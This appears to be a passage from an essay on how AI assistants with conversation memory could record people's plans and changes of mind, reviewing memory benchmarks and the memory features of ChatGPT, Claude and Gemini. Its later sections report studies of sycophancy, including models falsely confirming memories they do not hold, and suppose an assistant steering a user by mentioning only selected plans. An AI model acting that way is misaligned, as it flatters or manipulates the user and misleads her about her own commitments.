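Nora is unlikely to fill in such a record by hand, so software would have to extract her plans from what she says. It would first have to distinguish decisions from wishes. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change their behaviour, already make this distinction. *KMI* (2025), a dataset of Korean counselling dialogues, treats "I want to quit smoking" as a desire and "I think it's possible for me to quit" as a statement about ability. People say such things while still deciding whether to act. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) gives similar categories to a classifier, including one for a client's commitment not to change.

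Nora should also be able to check each entry against her own words. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) describes a method that makes this possible. A language model first extracts goals from part of an interview transcript. It is then given those goals with the same passage and finds the phrases the goals probably came from.

Classifying changes is harder, because existing categories mostly describe what changed, not why. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, distinguishes users who add a requirement, modify one, cancel one or redirect the whole task. In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), simulated users typically keep their main aim and add details, such as new features for a chair they want to buy. Adding details in this way is close to filling in a plan. But Nora's decision to accept the Leeds job would count as redirecting her plans whether she had learned something new or was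 only shuffling.

A silent lapse is especially easy to miss. Under the instructions in *Don't Box Me In* (2026), a model should report a revision only when the user clearly contradicts an earlier intention. This sensibly guards against guessing, but Nora's remark in July doesn't contradict any intention she stated earlier.

Language models also have trouble keeping track of which requests are still in effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools. In one task, the user asks for the price of four bags, suggests two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. The models' average accuracy depended on how the user presented the task:

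| How the user presented the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with extra clarifications | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change the user rejected | 47.4% |

Accuracy was lowest when the user rejected the change, even though this left the task the same. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or replaced material. A model might likewise record that Nora had left her course when she had only considered it one evening and decided against it. Chen and colleagues trained each of four models to match the answers it gave to the complete, up-to-date task, which raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

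Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Eight models completely solved between 58% and 64% of tasks when they received the final version directly, but between 18% and 26% when they had to work it out from a conversation with many changes. In a separate comparison of average scores, where 1 is perfect, models scored 0.73 in conversations without changes and 0.47 in conversations of the same length with changes, so length was not the main cause.

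Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding a component that tracks which requirements are still active and passes them to the model. This explicit record raised the average score on 125 tasks from 0.37 to 0.47. Two systems that shorten the conversation, one by summarising it, helped little or not at all, scoring 0.35 and 0.39. Even a perfectly accurate list of active requirements raised the score only to 0.55, well below the 0.78 that the model achieved when it received the task directly, so identifying the requirements more accurately would solve only part of the problem.

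Both studies measured whether models completed tasks, not whether they could reconstruct someone's plans over six months. The researchers also knew which requirements were in effect because they had written the changes. People's real remarks about their goals are less clear. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) analyses 4,352 messages from university students' conversations with an AI coach that helped them set goals. One student said, "I think I set kind of unrealistic goals". The student might have learned something about what is achievable, or might have been excusing a lapse.

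Some people want software to follow their progress over longer periods. In *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026), people discussed personal goals with an AI system, and some found that a single session gave them only a snapshot. They thought progress took weeks or months, and several asked for chat histories or tracking across conversations.

The component that Zhang and colleagues added removes outdated requirements and any conclusions that depend on them. This helps a model finish a task, but it would discard the record of abandoned plans that the planning view needs. If Nora is still taking the course in July, a list of her active plans would contain a job in Leeds, an online class and a £50 limit on clothes. It would not show that in April she decided to stay where she was and changed her mind three days later.

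## What assistants with conversation memory can track

An assistant's memory would show that Nora changed her mind in April only if the software kept her old decision when it stored the new one. As of late 2026, the main assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) keep both past conversations and a short description of the user, which the software revises as new information arrives. A user who looks up what the assistant remembers about her sees the description.

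### What the assistants keep and what they overwrite

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of separate items, such as a user's trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, these items tended to become outdated. A background process now draws on many conversations and rewrites ChatGPT's memory, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a continually updated summary that may leave out some of what the system can draw on. Some users can go back to the old list, which has a version history on some plans.

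The technology site Thurrott reports that OpenAI also objected to contradictions in the old list. One of the two entries in its example was "I'm training for a marathon". Suppose the other was "I've given up running". If both entries had dates, they would show that someone made a plan and later dropped it, which is not a contradiction. A summary that keeps only the newer entry omits that change.

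Claude's memory is a list of short files, one for each topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change once, and her next conversation starts from the new date. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* does not mention dates on the entries or a history of earlier versions. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations and link to them. Deleting a conversation does not delete the entries that came from it, so Nora could have an entry about Leeds but no record of how she decided.

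Gemini comes closest to keeping a history. Google (2026) describes a memory summary that users can view and edit. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary sorts details into categories such as work and relationships, and that users can check the history of changes. But a change to the summary need not reflect a change of mind. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats, though presumably she still had them. Gemini could then no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats.

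| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the user** | A summary that the system continually updates | A list of topics that the system updates during conversations | A summary in categories |
| **Earlier versions** | A version history of the old list, on some plans | None described | A history of changes |
| **Past conversations** | The system can draw on them | The system can search them, on paid plans | The system can draw on them |
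| **What the user can do** | Correct or delete items, or tell the assistant not to mention them | Read, edit or delete each topic | Add, edit or delete details |

An assistant could not tell Clara from Dora by the descriptions alone, but it might be able to from their old conversations. It can therefore track plans over time only if those conversations still exist and the software can rebuild a history from them. By default, Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months, which is long enough to cover Nora's course but not Emil's fifteen years in medicine.

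### Tests of updated facts and ordered changes

Developers mostly test whether an assistant is right about the present. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful facts forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current as time passes. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the company's own scores:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
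| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Accuracy over time improved most, though the newer system still fell short in about a quarter of cases. Accuracy in this sense requires an assistant to stop recommending restaurants in Singapore once the user is home, but not to recall that she had planned to stay for a month.

LongMemEval, a widely used public test, has a similar emphasis. It has 500 questions about a history of many conversations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes six types of question, plus cases in which the assistant should decline because the user never gave the answer. For the "knowledge update" questions, the assistant must distinguish an outdated fact from its correction. *Agent Zero Memory* keeps a timeline of when the user asserted each fact and when a later one replaced it, which is the kind of record the planning view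 requires. But a system can also do well on these questions while ignoring the older fact. *CALM* (2026), another memory system, instructs the model to answer with the newest well-supported update when memories conflict.

That instruction is sensible for a change of address, and it gives the right answer if someone asks on 10 April where Nora is going to work. It doesn't help determine whether she shuffled, because the evidence for that is the decision it leaves out. *MemLens* (2026), a test of 789 questions about conversations that include images, contains a harder version of the same task, in which a user's preference changes four times in a row and the model has to reason from the last one, though other questions in the test require models to put events in chronological order.

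PersonaMem tests how an assistant uses a long history of a user's preferences. According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), the relevant remarks are scattered among unrelated topics, and the model has to use them to recommend something, suggest new ideas or handle a new situation. A good recommendation should match the user's past preferences, constraints or goals, but Lena's conflict. What she wants in the evening supports recommending a bar, while what she wants in the morning supports recommending almost anything else. An assistant that only predicted what she would choose might serve the preference she is trying to resist.

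*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to what the planning view needs. It treats memory as a series of operations. An assistant may have to remember a fact, update it, forget it on request, or infer something from several clues. In the hardest cases, several operations follow one another, and the assistant has to recover the intermediate states and their order as well as the final state. The test hides the relevant remarks in long conversations about other tasks. Its answer key records each operation's trigger, target, and old and new values, along with the user's exact words.

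Hao and colleagues found that rebuilding an ordered history was far more fragile than any single operation, even for otherwise strong models. Newer models may do better than those they had tested by July 2026. They also found that systems that retrieved whole sessions did better than systems that retrieved single messages, and that memory services that kept longer passages did better than those that kept short, isolated facts. This makes sense in Nora's case, because "I'm taking the Leeds job after all" means little without the conversation around it, which might include a better offer.

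Even a model with a perfect score on MemOps might be unable to explain why Nora changed her mind in April, because the answer key doesn't include the user's reasons.

### Plans whose dates have passed

An assistant also has to deal with plans that a person made and then never mentioned again. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, studied what happens when a user returns to an old conversation after such a plan's date has passed. In their main example, Mary books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes include reminders to fast and go to bed early. On 5 June she returns and asks how to plan her evening. A good answer would neither tell her to fast nor assume that she had gone to the check-up, since she might have missed or moved it.

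The researchers wrote similar cases about visa interviews, thesis defences and other appointments, and collected 940 responses from five models. They kept the notes and plans the same but moved the date from before the appointment to after it. In some versions the model had to look up the date, and in others the researchers supplied the date or stated that the appointment had passed.

The models reliably looked up the date, but some noted in their reasoning that the appointment was over and still told the user to prepare for it. This mistake disappeared when the researchers stated that the date had passed. But models that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often assumed, without evidence, that the user had attended. Poor retrieval does not explain these mistakes, because the set-up gave the models the relevant notes. The results may not carry over to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because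 the cases were in Chinese and the tests used other models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

The first mistake is easy to fix because ordinary software can compare two dates before the model answers, but comparing dates doesn't show what Mary did. OpenAI's rewriting of "You're going to Singapore" as "You went to Singapore" has the same problem if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it. For the planning view, this is a serious error because it records an abandoned plan as one the user carried out.

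Su and colleagues compare the first mistake to one psychologists have observed in people, who sometimes repeat an action after the intention behind it has expired. Two other tests they cite, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, examine the opposite problem, in which an assistant fails to act on an intention at a set time.

### What never reaches the record

Even a perfect record of every conversation with an assistant would contain only what people had told it. Clara may never mention the cello to an assistant, because she needs no help with it. The plans that do most to organise a person's life may come up less often than minor problems, such as choosing a phone contract.

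People also change their plans outside their conversations with an assistant. Nora might drop her course after talking to her sister. ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on connected apps such as email, where the assistant might find that the college had refunded her fee. The assistant could tell from the refund that she had left that college, but not whether she had given up accounting or found a better course.

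Privacy settings create other gaps. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics. A resolution to stop drinking may well count as a health topic, so the plan that matters most to Lena's autonomy could be missing unless she had changed that setting. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, and all three assistants offer temporary or incognito conversations that aren't added to memory. People might use those conversations to discuss doubts they don't want stored. These are good reasons to leave things out, but someone who reads the record later cannot tell whether a topic was left out for privacy or never came up.

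What people tell an assistant depends on the moment. One evening, after failing a practice test, Nora might write that she has had enough of accounting, and then go to class the next day as usual. An assistant that updates its memory during the conversation could record that she had dropped one plan and made another, when she had only had a bad evening. The wording of a question can also affect what people say. If an assistant asks Nora about her goals for the year, she may come up with three on the spot, and the record would not show that she had none of them a minute earlier.

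Letting people correct the record helps fix mistakes, but they correct it from their present point of view. If Nora is happy in Leeds by August, she might delete the entry about deciding to stay because it no longer seems to matter. The record would then be tidier, but it would show less of how she got there.

### When the assistant helped to make the plan

Suppose the accounting course was the assistant's idea. In December Nora complained about her job, the assistant suggested retraining, and on 8 January she announced that she was starting. Her later plans, from the Tuesday class to the limit on clothes, all fit this one. The checks for consistency, coherence and continuity would give the same results if she had thought of the course herself, because they test only how her plans fit together once she has them, not who proposed the first one.

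On a historical view, this is an obvious defect in the record. A defender of the planning view can answer that an assistant's suggestion is only an origin, like the friend's suggestion that led Clara to the concert. But unlike the friend, who went home after making the suggestion, the assistant remains in the conversation, where it can propose the next step, give reasons for continuing and bring up the course whenever Nora's interest fades. It can therefore help sustain the plan as well as start it, and sustaining it does matter on the planning view.

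The assistant might resemble Hugo's implant, which revived whatever he had decided, or the neighbour's machine, which gave Clara the same plan every morning regardless. Which one it resembles depends on what it would have done if Nora had wanted to stop in March. If it would have helped her stop, it was supporting her decisions, but if it would have persuaded her to continue, it was keeping her to its own suggestion. The record doesn't show which it would have done, because she never tried to stop.

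Nora could also hand over a decision entirely. Suppose she had asked the assistant to choose in April, when she could not rank the job in Leeds against staying. It recommends Leeds because she said in January that she wanted more responsibility. If she considers this reason and finds it convincing, she has taken advice, as people do from friends. But the assistant has settled the question for her if she would have accepted either answer. The memory entry would be the same in both cases. Memory makes the problem worse because an assistant with a list of her values can find a personal reason for almost any recommendation, and when options cannot be ranked, there are good reasons on each side.

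Recording who first proposed each plan would help. The MemOps answer key accepts only the user's exact words as evidence, which stops software from treating an assistant's paraphrase as something the user said. But this rule would not catch a suggestion that Nora had adopted and repeated in her own words.

An assistant can also influence plans by agreeing too readily. Researchers call this "sycophancy", and several have asked whether memory increases it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in alignment-trained models. But profiles did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it builds them poorly, and information about the user's context did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

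The effect also depends on what counts as agreement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared ordinary and personalised responses from nine models. When people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, seven models used significantly more emotionally validating language when personalised, but personalisation did not systematically change whom the models blamed. When people asked for open-ended personal advice, personalised responses were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So an assistant with memory may be warmer towards Lena without accepting her excuses more readily.

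It is also unclear whether information about this particular user causes the effect, or whether any description of a person would have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests this by giving a model the same question with no profile, with the user's profile, or with the profile of someone as different from her as possible.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, distinguishes three kinds of sycophancy: accepting false statements of fact, always taking the user's side in moral disputes, and confirming memories that are not in the assistant's store. The third could be especially harmful here. In the bar, Lena might say that she had always meant to make an exception for old friends. If the assistant falsely confirmed that she had told it so, her drinking would look like part of the plan. The assistant would then be helping to deceive her, when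 it might have used its record to correct her.

### Four uses of a record

Developers' published rules for their models cover both the user's autonomy and her longer-term interests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, says the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term well-being. It accepts reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who does needs a different kind of help. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, allows the model to disagree politely when a request conflicts with the user's interests, as defined by her long-term goals, but says it should respect her final decision.

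These principles fit the planning view fairly well, since they concern what a person wants over time, regardless of where her goals came from. They leave open the difficult question of which decision is final if Lena decided one thing this morning and another tonight.

Nora's boots are a simpler case. Suppose she asks the assistant in May to find her a pair for about £130, and its memory contains her £50 limit on clothes. It could find the boots without mentioning the limit, mention it, ask whether it still stands, or refuse to help if she had earlier asked to be held to it.

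**Saying nothing** leaves the decision to Nora, who presumably remembers her own rule. The entry might be out of date, or she might have decided that work clothes don't count. Constant reminders would encourage her to treat the record as an authority on what she really wants. Users sometimes want this silence, and ChatGPT lets them mark a topic "Don't mention this again".

But an assistant that doesn't mention the record may still be using it. ChatGPT, for example, can use remembered details to word a web search. If the assistant left out every pair over £50 without telling her, it would be enforcing her rule and giving her no chance to say that her plans had changed. Saying nothing respects her decision only if the record does not influence the results, or if she can see that it does.

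An assistant that stays silent also does little to help someone who drifts from a plan. Schwenkler spent his morning on emails and library books without deciding not to write, and a reminder at eleven o'clock of the section he meant to finish might have been enough to get him writing.

**Mentioning the plan** gives a person information and leaves the choice to her. "In March you set a limit of £50 a month" works like a note in a diary, the kind of reminder Ferrero accepted. The date also helps her judge whether the plan is too old to matter, so assistants that overwrite old entries are less able to give dated reminders.

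An assistant could steer Nora using only true statements if it mentioned only the plans that favour one option. For example, she also said that she wanted a job with more responsibility, and mentioning that would support buying smart boots for work. She can reduce this risk by deciding what the assistant should raise. OpenAI says that users can tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when, so Nora could ask to hear about her limit whenever she shops for clothes, and the reminder would then carry out a policy of hers.

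**Asking whether the plan still stands** is better when the record may be wrong, as with Mary's check-up or Nora's course in July, because the answer corrects it. Asking also gives the user a chance to review the plan in light of new evidence, as Weimer's condition on maintaining attitudes requires. If the assistant suggested the plan, it has a further reason to ask now and then, and to make it easy for the user to say no.

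Asking the same question at the wrong moment can do harm, since plans are useful partly because they settle what to do. Holton advised people facing temptation not to reopen the question, and an assistant that asked Lena in the bar whether she still wanted to stay sober would reopen it for her. She would probably say no, sincerely, and the assistant would record a revision. If it asked at breakfast, she could consider the resolution without a drink in front of her. But asking every morning would suggest that her resolution was always provisional. It makes more sense to ask after a relevant change or on a date she has chosen.

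The strongest step an assistant could take is **holding someone to a commitment** made in advance. Lena might tell the assistant one morning not to help her find a bar after six, whatever she says then. The best argument for refusing her that evening is that she asked for it, and she knows her own pattern better than anyone else does. If the assistant drops the restriction as soon as she objects, the restriction won't help her on the only evenings when she needs it. Supporters of self-binding directives made a similar argument.

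But unlike the patients they seemed to have in mind, Lena at six o'clock can usually still make the decision herself. An assistant that blocks her works like Ulysses's ropes, so it may protect her plans for the next day without making her self-governing that evening. The assistant might also be wrong about her, since she could have reconsidered over several weeks, in conversations with her doctor that it never saw, and settled on moderate drinking.

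If the assistant only refuses to search for bars, Lena can open a map, but if it also manages her payments or her front door, a mistaken record could trap her. Such a restriction therefore needs much clearer evidence than a reminder does. An old remark such as "I should really drink less" is not enough, since it may be only a wish. The assistant should restrict her only if she explicitly asked for it, in words she can look up, with an end date and an exception for emergencies.

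She also needs a way out that does not depend on persuading the assistant that her reasons are good, because the assistant cannot reliably tell a change of mind from an excuse. It could let her cancel the restriction on any morning, with effect from that evening. If she has really changed her mind, she will still want to cancel it in the morning. The drawback is that she could not lift the restriction in the evening for a good reason that could not wait, such as a farewell drink with a friend who is leaving the country that night.
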